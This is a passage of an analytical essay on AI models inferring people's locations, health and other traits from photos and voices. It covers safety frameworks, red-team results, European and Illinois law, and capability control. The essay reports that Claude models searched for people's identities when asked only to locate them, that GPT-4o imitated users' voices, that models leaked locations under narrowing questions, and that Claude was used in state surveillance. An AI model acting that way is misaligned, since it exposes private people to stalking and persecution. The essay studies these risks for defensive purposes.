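The main reason for the absence is the high threshold for harm. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its other document has a lower threshold and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Inference tends to cause small harms spread over many incidents. If fraudsters used inferred ages and illnesses to cheat a million people out of $1,000 each, the losses would total $1 billion, but arguably from a million incidents. At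 $1,000 each, it would take 200 million victims for losses to reach $200 billion.

OpenAI has four other criteria for tracking a risk, and locating people from photos meets them reasonably well. There must be a plausible route to harm, and Anthropic reports that people already misuse AI models for surveillance. The ability must be measurable, which it is. The harm must be immediate or impossible to undo, and a victim can't undo a stalker's discovery of their address. The harm must also have been out of reach with the tools of 2021, but OpenAI counts a large change in cost or scale, and vision-language models have made profiling people from photos far cheaper. Inference would usually fail the severity criterion, though a government's use of it to hunt down thousands of protesters could qualify.

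OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the framework's criteria. The company does include manipulation in its document for regulators, where it calls its approach to the risk exploratory. Whether a capability is covered can therefore depend on which definition of harm applies.

The European code could more easily cover this kind of inference, since fundamental rights in the EU include the protection of personal data. But the AI Act, the law behind the code, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a literal reading, Mythos Preview's ability to work out where photos were taken might qualify, because it is well ahead of what open-weight models can do. Recognising a speaker's sex would not, since nearly every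 audio model can do it. The definition is therefore poorly suited to abilities that are worrying because cheap models have them too.

Signatories must also send a first report within 15 days of learning that their model probably led to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. Reporting works only if somebody notices the breach, and a job applicant who didn't know that her voice had counted against her would have no reason to complain.

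OpenAI's categories may change soon. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that in late September the company was still working on a framework for new training practices. Both announcements came from concerns about hacking and misbehaving models, so there is little reason to expect a category for personal inference.

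### What developers test outside the categories

Developers also test for harms below these thresholds. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to provoke harmful or unexpected behaviour. OpenAI asked them to look for new capabilities as well as known problems, and their topics included geolocation, identifying people and attributing traits to speakers.

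While testing this model, OpenAI noticed that it occasionally imitated a user's voice, so exploratory testing can evidently find an ability that nobody had planned. The company then built a classifier that checks whether the output matches an approved voice and ends the conversation if it does not. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.

OpenAI also published scores for an early version of GPT-4o and the version it deployed:

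| Desired behaviour | Early version | Deployed version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to identify a speaker by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Identify the source of a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |
| Refuse or hedge, as appropriate, on questions about a speaker's traits | 60% | 84% |

None of these figures measures how accurately GPT-4o could identify people or infer their traits. A model that could not tell any two voices apart could still score 100% in the first row by refusing every time. The last row combines refusals of questions about traits such as intelligence with hedged answers about traits such as accent. If the test contained equal numbers of both kinds of question, 84% could mean 100% on one kind and 68% on the other.

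Two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) has even less on the subject. Red teamers again covered speaker identification and sensitive traits. They began with a version that had no safety training, which would have been well suited to measuring ability, but OpenAI published no scores for either topic. The published safety scores for "personal data" were 96% on difficult prompts from real users, the same as the previous voice model, and 97% on synthetic prompts, up from 90%. OpenAI does not explain what this category contains, and it may mostly consist of requests for somebody's address or phone number, which have little to do with how a speaker sounds.

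The safety committee decided that neither GPT-Live model could plausibly reach High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement without help from a stronger model. OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests because GPT-Live is less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. That is a reasonable shortcut for research ability, but it would be a poor one for inferring personal attributes from voices, since a model can be better at hearing than another model even if it is worse at programming.

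Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a model that accepts text, images, sound and video and produces video with sound. The model therefore has the inputs and outputs needed to give a photographed person a voice, as Seedance 2.0 did. Google DeepMind names "unintentional model failure modes through benign use" as one of its two main safety concerns, and has held back a feature that changes what people say in a video. The card has no results on whether a generated voice resembles that of the person pictured.

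Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has gone further. Besides running the location tests, it generated social media posts for fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. In 200 tasks, models had to work out which accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook belonged to the same person, and which people an intelligence agency would care about. Mythos Preview was the best at linking accounts, and the open-weight Kimi K3 did about as well on the easy and medium tasks, which made up two thirds of the total. A typical task contained 37,000 words, which would take a human analyst about two and a half hours to read, and Mythos Preview finished in about 11 minutes.

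The posts were artificial and sometimes repetitive, so Anthropic treats the scores as a comparison between models, not as a forecast of success with real accounts. Anthropic measured what the models could do, and has since added classifiers to block such misuse. But its tests on real tweets did not elicit everything they could do, because it restricted searches and did not let models build up a file on a user over several turns. It hesitates to lift these limits because a more thorough test would expose real people. Identifying a real person in a test already does part of the harm, whereas developers of biological tests can ask about dangerous steps without anyone making a weapon.

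### Why inference slips through

A team that works from a list of weapons and cyberattacks has no reason to check whether a model can infer depression from someone's voice. The lists could still grow, because Google DeepMind continues to look for other areas of severe risk and OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories" that may later qualify for tracking. So far that list consists of autonomy, self-replication, deceiving evaluators, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

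OpenAI sets a high threshold for its list so that the gravest risks get enough attention, and covering every harm would probably leave less for each of them. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. These are good reasons to keep most personal inference out of a framework for catastrophes, but the companies still need another process to measure it, and the published results for GPT-Live contain little evidence of one.

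The scores that developers do publish mostly measure refusals. This makes some sense for a model that people can use only through the developer's service, because a refusal is what a curious user gets. But refusals depend on wording, as He and colleagues found with GPT-4o. OpenAI avoids this problem in its biology tests by using a version of the model that rarely refuses, and it could test voice inference the same way with little new technique. A high refusal rate also doesn't stop a model from inferring attributes without saying so.

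Publishing accuracy scores also carries a risk, because stalkers can use them to choose a model. A developer could share exact figures with regulators and publish only a range. But outside researchers publish exact figures anyway, so withholding them would achieve little for models already on the market.

Test recordings can also lack the information that would make an inference possible. For GPT-4o, OpenAI turned written questions into speech with its own voice generator. Let V be a speaker's trait and A the recording. If every question comes in the same voice, the trait never varies, so

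H(V) = 0, and therefore I(V;A) = 0

and the test cannot reveal inference however capable the model is. Using more voices helps with sex and accent. But a synthetic speaker has no income and no illness, so there is no right answer for the model to find. For GPT-Live, OpenAI also used recordings from consenting users, but it first took steps to remove personal information and then transcribed them. The card leaves open whether the model received the sound or only the transcript. If it was the transcript, the voice played no part in the test.

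Synthetic speech is still the best tool for detecting silent inference, because it can present identical words in many voices. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-4o, using 27 English voice samples from speakers from many countries, and found no significant difference in its answers to general knowledge and common-sense questions or in its safety behaviour. He et al. found a gap between men and women when they asked about promotions, but it was small enough to be due to chance. The results may differ because a trivia question has one right answer whoever asks it, whereas a judgement about a person leaves more room for the voice to influence the answer.

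Another gap comes from testing each modality separately. OpenAI ran most of GPT-4o's dangerous-capability tests on text, with persuasion as the exception. This is sensible for weapons, since a recipe is equally dangerous spoken or written. But a combined system can infer personal attributes better than its parts can, as it did when Wang and colleagues paired an audio model with a language model. GPT-Live can pass difficult questions to a stronger model. OpenAI tested the two together for disallowed content, but those tests did not measure how much they could infer about a speaker.

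Testing every combination of input and attribute is impractical. Ten kinds of input and 30 attributes give 300 combinations, and if the model can receive two kinds of input at once, the 45 possible pairs add 1,350 more. Most of these would probably reveal nothing, so developers rely on red teamers to explore. Red teamers did discover the imitated voices, but anybody can hear that a machine is copying them. Radiologists could not see race in an X-ray, so a red teamer would not have thought to ask about it. Even one who did ask would need to know the patient's race to recognise a correct answer.

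### Who found the known cases

| Case | Who reported it | When | Before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP recognises places in photos | OpenAI | 2021 | Yes, during development |
| GPT-4V narrows down where a photo was taken | OpenAI | 2023 | Yes |
| Language models infer traits from Reddit comments | Staab and colleagues | 2023 | No |
| Vision-language models infer traits from photos of rooms | Tömekçe and colleagues | 2024 | No |
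| GPT-4o imitates the user's voice | OpenAI | 2024 | Yes, while testing the voice mode |
| CheXzero's vectors indicate a patient's age, sex and race | Yang, Liu and colleagues | 2025 | No |
| GPT-4o names public figures from new recordings | He and colleagues | 2025 | No |
| Audio models infer a speaker's accent and perhaps income | Wang and colleagues | January 2026 | No |
| Seedance 2.0 gives a man in a photo his own voice | Pan Tianhong, a user | February 2026 | During limited testing |
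| Claude models search for the identity of people they were only meant to locate | Anthropic | September 2026 | Published after release |

None of these discoveries came from testing a model against a threshold in a safety framework. Anthropic's came closest, but it was also incidental, because the team noticed the searches for people's identities while reading transcripts of a location test.

The table makes developers look somewhat worse than they are. A company that finds and removes an ability before release may never mention it, and outsiders can usually test only what is already available. OpenAI had also foreseen that GPT-4o might identify speakers, since it trained the model to refuse. A paper by He and colleagues measured how well it could do so. Governments pay for some of this outside work. The UK's AI Security Institute funded a project by three universities and a campaign group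 on working out where photos were taken, which resulted in Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide*.

Pan's discovery took two days. He had an advantage over most testers because he had used his own picture and knew what he sounded like. Developers could easily do the same by asking red teamers to test models on their own photos, recordings and X-rays. Such tests would still miss abilities that are detectable only across many people, such as inferring income with 60% accuracy when guessing would give 50%.

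### A grid for finding unexpected inferences

To find unintended inferences, a developer could recruit 400 volunteers. Each would supply 12 kinds of input, such as a fixed sentence read aloud, a photo of a hand and a photo of a kitchen, and answer 25 yes-or-no questions, each about one personal attribute. A grid with a row for each kind of input and a column for each attribute would have 300 cells.

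For each cell, the model would receive the same kind of input from two people of the same sex and similar age, only one of whom has the attribute, and would have to pick that person. The two would appear in random order, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a general tendency to answer "yes" would not help. Without matching on age and sex, a model could seem to detect diabetes when it was only picking the older person. The developer would use a version of the model that rarely refuses, as in the tests for weapons capabilities.

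With 100 pairs per cell, the whole grid takes 30,000 questions. Tömekçe and colleagues paid about two cents per label for GPT-4V in 2024. At that price, the screening would cost around $600, or perhaps twice that because every question contains two inputs. Recruiting the volunteers would cost far more.

Suppose one corner of the grid looks like this, with invented numbers of correct choices out of 100:

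| Input | Has diabetes | Income above the median | Grew up in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence, read aloud | 52 | 57 | 63 |
| Photo of a kitchen | 66 | 71 | 55 |
| Photo of a hand | 61 | 49 | 51 |

If 60 or more correct choices count as a hit, a model that only guesses will produce a hit in 2.8% of cells, or eight or nine in the whole grid. Repeating the test on each hit with 100 new pairs would leave an average of about 0.24 false hits. With so few pairs per cell, the screen often misses weak signals. It would catch an inference that is right 65% of the time in nearly nine cases out of ten, but one that is right 60% of the time in only about half.

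Hits that survive still need to be checked for guessing, open cues, memory and confounds. In the example, the kitchen photos may show boxes of insulin that the model can read, so the researchers would mask legible text and retest. Everyone spoke the same sentence, so the words cannot reveal who grew up in a city, but street noise in the recording might. The surprising result from the hand photos could reflect something in the skin, a plaster on a pricked fingertip, or the fact that the volunteers with diabetes took their photos at a clinic. Developers who have signed the *Code of Practice for GPAI* should already know such checks, because its examples of sound evaluation include controlling for confounders and keeping test data out of training.

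The number of volunteers also limits which attributes can be tested. A hundred separate pairs require 100 people with the attribute and 100 without it, so in a pool of 400 volunteers, at least a quarter must have it. For rarer conditions, the developer would have to recruit patients and record everyone with the same equipment in the same room.

Testing only a model's answers would miss some abilities, as it did with the speech models and Parkinson's disease. For every cell, a developer could also train a classifier on the model's internal vectors with little effort, using different volunteers to train and test it. This matters most before releasing an open-weight model, since anyone can then train such a classifier on its vectors. To catch inferences the model makes but doesn't state, further rows could present the same words in different voices and ask the model for a decision, such as whom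 to promote, instead of a trait.

The grid still contains only attributes somebody thought of. To find others, the researchers could have the model write ten claims about each volunteer from a single input. They would mix these with ten claims the model had written about someone else of the same age and sex, and the volunteer would mark each claim true or false without knowing whom it was written about. Volunteers would accept vague claims, such as that a person values close friendships, equally often from both sets. If they accepted 55% of the claims about themselves and 40% of those about the other person, the input would account for the difference of 15 percentage points. The researchers could then sort the claims by topic and add a column to the grid for any topic that accounted for much of the difference.

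## The case for treating it as a privacy problem

Such a grid would tell a developer which inferences a model can make, but not which of them wrong anybody. The argument that some of them violate privacy has three steps:

1. People have a claim over certain facts about themselves, such as where they sleep and what illnesses they have.
2. Inferring such a fact can harm them as much as disclosing it.
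3. Anyone who produces the inference therefore owes a justification, just as someone who disclosed the fact would.

The first step assumes only that other people should not learn or pass on certain facts about someone without a good reason, which few would deny about a medical diagnosis. Such a claim over a fact is weaker than ownership. If two people have dinner together, that is a fact about both of them, and either may mention it.

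Inferring personal information can have the same consequences as disclosing it. A stalker can find someone's home by working out the address from the view off a balcony, just as they could by reading it on an envelope. Privacy International lists tracking, gendered threats and commercial misuse among the risks of using AI to work out where people's photos were taken. However, an inference may not break anyone's promise of confidentiality, as a disclosure often does, so the argument needs an account of privacy that does not depend on a broken promise.

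The conclusion is that these inferences need a justification, which is a much weaker restriction than a ban. A blind person who wants to know what a friend looks like has one, and so does an investigator trying to locate footage of an air strike. The requirement applies to inferences that someone produces or acts on, not to private thoughts.

### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) sought to explain why surveillance in public places can violate privacy even though everyone there is in plain view. She argued that every social setting has norms about who may learn what, and that privacy consists in information flowing according to those norms.

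*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow of information by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle", or the condition under which the information flows, such as consent or a court warrant. Changing one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. For example, one company recording what is in someone's trolley on ten different days is a different flow from ten shoppers each glancing at it on one of those days.

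A flow of information that breaks an established norm may still be an improvement, so Nissenbaum judges it by whose interests it serves or damages, how it affects values such as political freedom, and whether it helps or undermines the purpose of the setting. For example, if patients fear that their employers will learn their diagnoses, some will stop seeing doctors, which undermines the purpose of medicine.

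Inference changes the type of information. Nissenbaum argues that the flow of an inferred fact therefore needs its own assessment, and that the ability to infer a fact does not justify doing so. Rules for step counts do not automatically apply to heart disease, or the reverse. She rejects a common commercial view that a company that legitimately holds some data may derive whatever it likes from them, and compares it to defending a fertiliser bomb on the grounds that its ingredients are harmless. Under that view, a medical insurer could buy a fitness app's records of weight and step counts and predict its customers' heart disease under the app's privacy terms.

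The theory has weak points, several of which Nissenbaum acknowledges. Established norms may reflect the interests of powerful people, and new practices may have no established norm to compare them with. Norms also apply to information that means something to people, such as "address" or "diagnosis", while a mouse click or a pattern of pixels means nothing until someone interprets it. This last problem is acute for multimodal models, because the vectors computed from an X-ray can indicate a patient's race, but it is hard to say which norm has been broken before anyone infers race from them.

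### A holiday photo

Suppose Ana posts a picture of her breakfast on a hotel balcony to 40 friends. One of them shares it in a public group, where a stranger copies it and asks a model where it was taken.

| Parameter | Ana shows her friends | The stranger asks a model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
| Sender | Ana | The friend who shared the photo, and the service that answers |
| Recipient | 40 friends | A man she has never met |
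| Type of information | A breakfast with a view | The hotel where she is sleeping |
| Transmission principle | Trust among friends | Without her knowledge |

Four of the five parameters have changed. The stranger satisfies his curiosity or a worse motive, while Ana loses some safety and some freedom to travel without being followed. Friends share holiday pictures to stay in touch, and they would share fewer if each one could lead a stranger to their hotel. The inference therefore fails on interests, values and the purpose of the setting. This conclusion doesn't depend on Ana having kept anything secret or on the stranger having promised her anything.

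Now suppose he asks six months later because he liked the view and wants to book a room. The photo and the model's answer are identical, but the answer now tells him about a hotel and hardly anything about Ana. The two cases differ in timing and in what he means to do with the answer, and none of the five parameters clearly covers his purpose. Anupam Datta, who has worked on formal versions of the theory, urged Nissenbaum to add a parameter for use, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. The two cases are a good reason to add it. They also show how hard it would be for a model to apply the theory, because it has only the photo and whatever the user tells it.

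### A right to reasonable inferences

Nissenbaum's theory gives reasons for judging an inference but does not give Ana a right that she could enforce. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), propose one. It would apply to "high-risk inferences", meaning those that damage someone's privacy or reputation, and those that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before making such inferences, an organisation would have to explain

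- why the data are an acceptable basis for them;
- why they are relevant and acceptable for the purpose;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could afterwards challenge an inference as unreasonable.

An employer might want to infer applicants' education from recorded interviews. A voice is a doubtful basis for this, and the inference is irrelevant because applicants already list their degrees. It is also unreliable, since only one of the 13 models in the HearSay benchmark beat chance on education. The proposal would rule out this use without banning audio models. A clinic that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease from a retinal photo could probably justify this inference on all three points.

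Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data because European law gives people weaker rights to see, correct or delete an inference than the data behind it. The EU Court of Justice has mostly applied data protection law to the data used in an evaluation, and has left complaints about the evaluation itself to other laws. The "right to reasonable inferences" that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose would have to coexist with trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business.

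Their proposal fits an organisation that plans a specific inference for a known purpose. The developer of a general chatbot has no such plan and cannot justify in advance an inference that nobody foresaw. The developer could justify whole classes of inference, such as working out where photos of people in private places were taken. People could challenge any other inference only after the model had made it.

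### European law in late 2026

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". In *YS* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the facts about an applicant in a residence-permit file were personal data but that the official's legal analysis of them was not. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that the definition includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. In 2019, Wachter and Mittelstadt considered the status of inferences disputed, but a model's guess at an identifiable person's age or illness is very probably personal data, because it is much more like an examiner's comment than a legal analysis.

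Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal traits such as ethnicity, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. Organisations may process such data only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. In case C-184/20 (2022), a Lithuanian ethics commission wanted to publish a manager's declaration of interests online, including his partner's name. The name is not sensitive in itself, but it can reveal his sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait counts as processing sensitive data.

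Later rulings went further. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court held that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. In a 2024 case about online pharmacies (C-21/23), it treated orders for medicines as health data even though the customer might be buying for someone else. An inference can therefore be sensitive data even if it is unintended, uncertain or wrong.

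Read literally, these rulings cover more data as models improve. If a model can infer diabetes from a photo of a kitchen, the photo indirectly reveals health information, and almost any other photo might too. Under the GDPR's preamble, photographs are not sensitive data in every case, which weighs slightly against this reading. A workable reading would apply Article 9 once someone draws the inference or processes the photo in order to draw it, but the Court has not decided when Article 9 applies to general AI models.

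The EU is also revising the law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). One proposal would have made the definition of personal data depend on whether the organisation holding the information can identify the person. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

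The EU member states also want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb sees "massive loopholes for AI" in their position. None of this is law yet, because the member states must first negotiate with the European Parliament. On 17 November, the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as plans.

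The AI Act regulates AI systems as products. Since February 2025 it has banned biometric categorisation, which means sorting individuals by their biometric data (such as a face or voice), if the aim is to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It has also banned inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban on biometric categorisation does not list age, income, health or location. Models usually infer location from buildings and road signs rather than from people's bodies.

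The Act also defines both kinds of system by their purpose. A company that sells an app for guessing people's religion from their faces breaks the law. A general chatbot that learned to do the same in training is harder to fit into the definition, since nobody built it for that. The GDPR, as the Court reads it, covers inferences a company never wanted, while the AI Act's bans target intended ones.

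### Voiceprints in Illinois

The best-known American law on the subject, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, protects identifiers such as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. A private entity must inform people in writing and obtain their written release before collecting these identifiers. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. People file hundreds of these suits a year, according to He and colleagues.

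The Act concerns identification, so a model that infers only a speaker's age probably does not violate it. He et al. argue that a model able to name people by their voices may have stored the equivalent of a voiceprint. That is plausible for the public figures GPT-4o recognised, but courts would have to accept that a pattern spread over a model's parameters is a voiceprint.

In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued the company after his friends uploaded photos of him. Facebook had computed a "face signature" for each face in the photos. A federal appeals court ruled that these signatures fell outside Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act because they could not identify him. By the same reasoning, the Act covers the vectors that a chatbot computes from a stranger's photo only if someone could use them to identify the person.

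### Who answers for a stranger's photo

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a woman he saw on a train and asks a model for her age, religion and neighbourhood. European law treats the parties very differently.

| Who | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A private user | Possibly exempt | No duties for purely personal use |
| The company running the chatbot | Needs a legal basis, and an exception under Article 9 for her religion | Banned from offering a system meant to infer religion from faces |
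| An employer who does this to applicants | Fully covered | Banned from inferring religion from faces, or emotions from faces and voices |
| The developer of an open-weight model that the user runs at home | Covered for its own training data, but not for this photo | Banned only if it offers the model for such a purpose |

The company will probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the woman's. That may justify inferring her approximate age, but inferring her neighbourhood is much harder to defend because she gains nothing and could be in danger. To infer her religion, the company needs an exception under Article 9. She has not consented, and the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public" does not fit, since being visible on a train does not publish her faith. To comply with the law, the service should decline that part of the request.

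Morally, the user bears most of the responsibility because he chose the target and the questions. The company shares it if it could foresee such requests, and developers of vision-language models have been able to foresee them since at least 2023. The company bears more of it when the user did not ask for the inference. In Anthropic's test with tweets, some models searched for people's identities when asked only to locate them. If a commercial service did that, its user could hardly be blamed.

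The law thus differs from the moral judgement, since it applies most easily to the company and least easily to the user. This is sensible as long as every request goes through a company. But a user who runs an open-weight model on his own computer is the only person processing the photo, and he is also the most likely to be exempt.

Privacy law also fits silent inference poorly. If a model gives an applicant a lower score because of her voice without stating any trait, she has no inferred fact to see or correct. She could still have a claim under American employment law, which He and colleagues discuss alongside privacy law, because it prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion and sex.

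### Objections

Consent is the usual way to make the use of personal data legitimate, but nobody can consent to an inference that nobody foresaw. Some critics think this makes the privacy approach unworkable. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) had already rejected relying so heavily on consent, because doing so assumes that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. On her theory, consent is one transmission principle among many, so a norm against strangers learning where Ana sleeps applies even if she has never heard of AI geolocation. But somebody else then has to decide what the norms are, and people from different cultures or generations may disagree with the result.

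The exemption for private users is a more practical problem. The GDPR does not apply to "purely personal or household" activity, so it may not cover the people most likely to look up a stranger. The Court reads the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it refused to apply it to a woman who had described colleagues from her parish on a public web page, and in 2014 to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Uploading a stranger's photo, like filming the street, involves someone outside the household, but a user who keeps the answer to himself has a better case than either of them. Even if he is exempt, the law still covers companies that provide the means for private processing, according to its preamble. This answers the objection when he uses a company's chatbot, but not when he runs a downloaded model himself.

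Even a false inference can harm privacy. One objection is that a model that wrongly labels a man as gay has not exposed his orientation. The Court has rejected this objection as a matter of law, but it has some moral force, because what he suffers resembles defamation more than exposure. However, he can often refute the label only by disclosing the truth, which he may also want to keep private. Someone wrongly flagged as ill, for example, might have to show an employer their medical records.

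People also constantly draw inferences about one another, and nobody asks them to justify it. Nissenbaum discusses Sherlock Holmes, who infers a suspect's movements from the mud on his shoes. She also discusses a story told by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest mentions at a party that the first person to confess to him was a murderer. Later, a guest greets the priest and says he was the first person to confess to him, and everyone who heard both remarks can infer that the guest is a murderer.

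However, norms apply to human inferences too. A doctor who notices signs of Parkinson's disease in a stranger on a train may think what she likes, but it would be wrong for her to tell the other passengers or write to the man's employer. A model's inference reaches someone as soon as it appears in an answer, so it is more like telling the passengers than thinking privately. The comparison with human inference still rules out the extreme position that every inference about a person needs a justification, because a model hardly changes anything by writing down what any passer-by could see at a glance, such as that someone is about 40.

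Finally, most privacy rights come too late. Ana can ask a company to delete its record of her hotel, but the stranger already knows where it is, and she may never learn that he asked. Rights to see and delete data work best against organisations that keep files and make repeated decisions, such as insurers and employers, and do little against a single person who needs the answer once. For this reason, Wachter and Mittelstadt want the justification in advance, and the GDPR already requires companies to assess risky processing before they start. Both measures depend on the company anticipating the inference, unless the model can recognise an improper request when it arrives.

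### Whether models recognise the norms

Yang et al. tested this with 1,200 real photos chosen for features such as bystanders, children and protests. For each photo, human annotators marked whether a model should withhold the location, name only the city or country, or give the exact place. Pairs of annotators agreed well on a sample of 200 photos. The researchers asked each model to choose among the same three options, and separately just asked it where the photo was taken.

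| Model | Chose the right level | Answered at the right level | Revealed too much | Revealed too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 48% | 46% | 7% |
| o3 | 53% | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | 49% | 12% | 39% |

No model's answers scored higher than o3's. Under a manipulative prompt, GPT-5 revealed too much in 61% of cases and never too little, so naming the exact place must have been the right response in the other 39%. A program that always named the exact place would therefore have scored about 39%, only 11 points below o3.

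GPT-5 and Gemini were much better at choosing a level of disclosure than at keeping to it. Part of the gap may be due to the prompts, since the multiple-choice prompt included a summary of the annotators' guidelines and the plain question did not. The gap therefore does not by itself show that the models fail to apply norms they have learned. The guidelines also drew on privacy law and told annotators to withhold the location of protests and children. A model whose answers differed from the annotators' may have followed another defensible norm.

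Even a user with no malicious intent can get a model to reveal too much. Among the photos whose location the annotators wanted withheld, GPT-5 revealed something more specific than it should have in 84% of cases when asked directly, and in 99% when the researchers asked for the country first and then narrowed the question down. For o3, the rate rose from 72% to 99%, although the same model resisted the manipulative prompt fairly well. Each small question can seem acceptable even if the final answer reveals too much. Showing GPT-5 three similar photos with suitable answers reduced how often it revealed too much by 24.9%.

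Wang and Zhang (2026), in *MPCI-Bench*, found a wider gap between judging and acting when models work as assistants that send emails and messages. They wrote 1,026 pairs of stories, with sharing the same picture appropriate in one and inappropriate in the other. Given only the bare scenarios, GPT-4o told appropriate from inappropriate sharing with 96% accuracy. When it had to complete a task for which the picture was useful, it leaked sensitive visual information in 90% of the inappropriate cases and sensitive text in 44%. The exact figures are less certain because GPT-4o also helped write the stories and judged the results. The test also measures whether a model shares a picture it already has, not whether it refrains from inferring something new.

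In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on the photos from Yang et al. They trained a simple classifier to predict the appropriate level from a model's internal vectors just before the model began to answer. The classifier was right 54–59% of the time, while the models' answers were right only 28–47% of the time.

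This does not mean that the models had recognised the norm. The classifier was trained on photos with the annotators' labels, so it may have learned from those labels that faces and crowds usually call for discretion, while the models had only detected the faces and crowds.

Chen and colleagues then used that information to change the answers. They averaged the vectors for photos at each of the three levels and drew a line, a, through the averages. For a new photo with vector h, the position along this line is

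u = (h − h̄) · a

where h̄ is the average over all the photos used to build the line. Two cut-off values of u divide the line into the three levels. If u calls for withholding the location, the system adds a vector that pushes the answer towards saying less, and if u permits an exact answer, it adds one that pushes towards more detail. For Qwen3.5-4B, this reduced the share of locations revealed against the annotators' wishes from 83% to 54%. A written privacy policy in the prompt had left it at 87%, while retraining the model on suitable answers brought it down to 30%.

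Even the retrained model revealed nearly a third of the locations it should have withheld. All of these methods also use only the photo and the question, so they would not distinguish the man who wants to find Ana from the one who wants to book her hotel.

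## The case for treating it as a capability-control problem

The privacy argument turns on who learns where Ana is sleeping. A different argument starts from the fact that any stranger can now find out for a few cents. It concludes that developers or governments should limit what models can do, what they may receive or who may use them, whatever data is involved. This is called capability control, and the argument for it has four steps:

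1. Much of what kept people hidden was the cost of analysing information about them, not the secrecy of that information.
2. AI models remove most of this cost.
3. The harm therefore comes from the skill, whoever holds the data.
4. So someone has to govern the skill, or access to it.

The first step in the argument is that much of what protects people from intelligence agencies is, as Anthropic wrote when it published its location tests, "not secrecy so much as cost". The useful data is often online, for sale or already in an agency's files, but analysts' time is expensive.

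Suppose that analysing one person's data costs c, that it succeeds with probability p, and that success is worth b. A profit-seeker will do it only if

p · b > c

A fraudster who would make $50 from one in ten of the people he profiles can expect to make $5 per person (p · b = $5). If an analyst needs two and a half hours at $40 an hour to profile someone, c is $100 and the fraudster profiles no one. If a model does it for $1, everyone becomes worth profiling, even though their data is no less secret than before.

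Costs have fallen by at least that much. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that having a model work out where a photo was taken cost between 12 and 17 cents, including web searches. For a million dollars, an agency could have analysts research 10,000 people or have a model examine about six million photos.

The third step is too strong, because a skill causes harm only when there is data to use it on and someone who wants to misuse it. A more defensible version is that the skill is what has changed and a few companies can still influence it, while the photos are already public and stalkers already existed. The fourth step then follows only if controls on models work better than controls elsewhere, so most of the argument depends on how well those controls work.

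### Surveillance with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has the most direct evidence that models are replacing analysts. It describes surveillance operations that Anthropic shut down between January and July 2026, most of them linked to governments.

In China, one operator probably ran an entire intelligence desk for religious affairs. The operator used Claude to turn sources in several languages into dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, members of Falun Gong and others, with a template for recording anything the state could use as leverage. According to Anthropic, a unit that once had many teams of analysts now produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office.

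Some of this work was attribute inference. A customer linked to S2T, a commercial surveillance vendor, gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and asked for the posters' location, political leanings and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with confidence ratings. Another operator, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to search messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups for people in Syria who might be easier to recruit because of money troubles or separation from their families.

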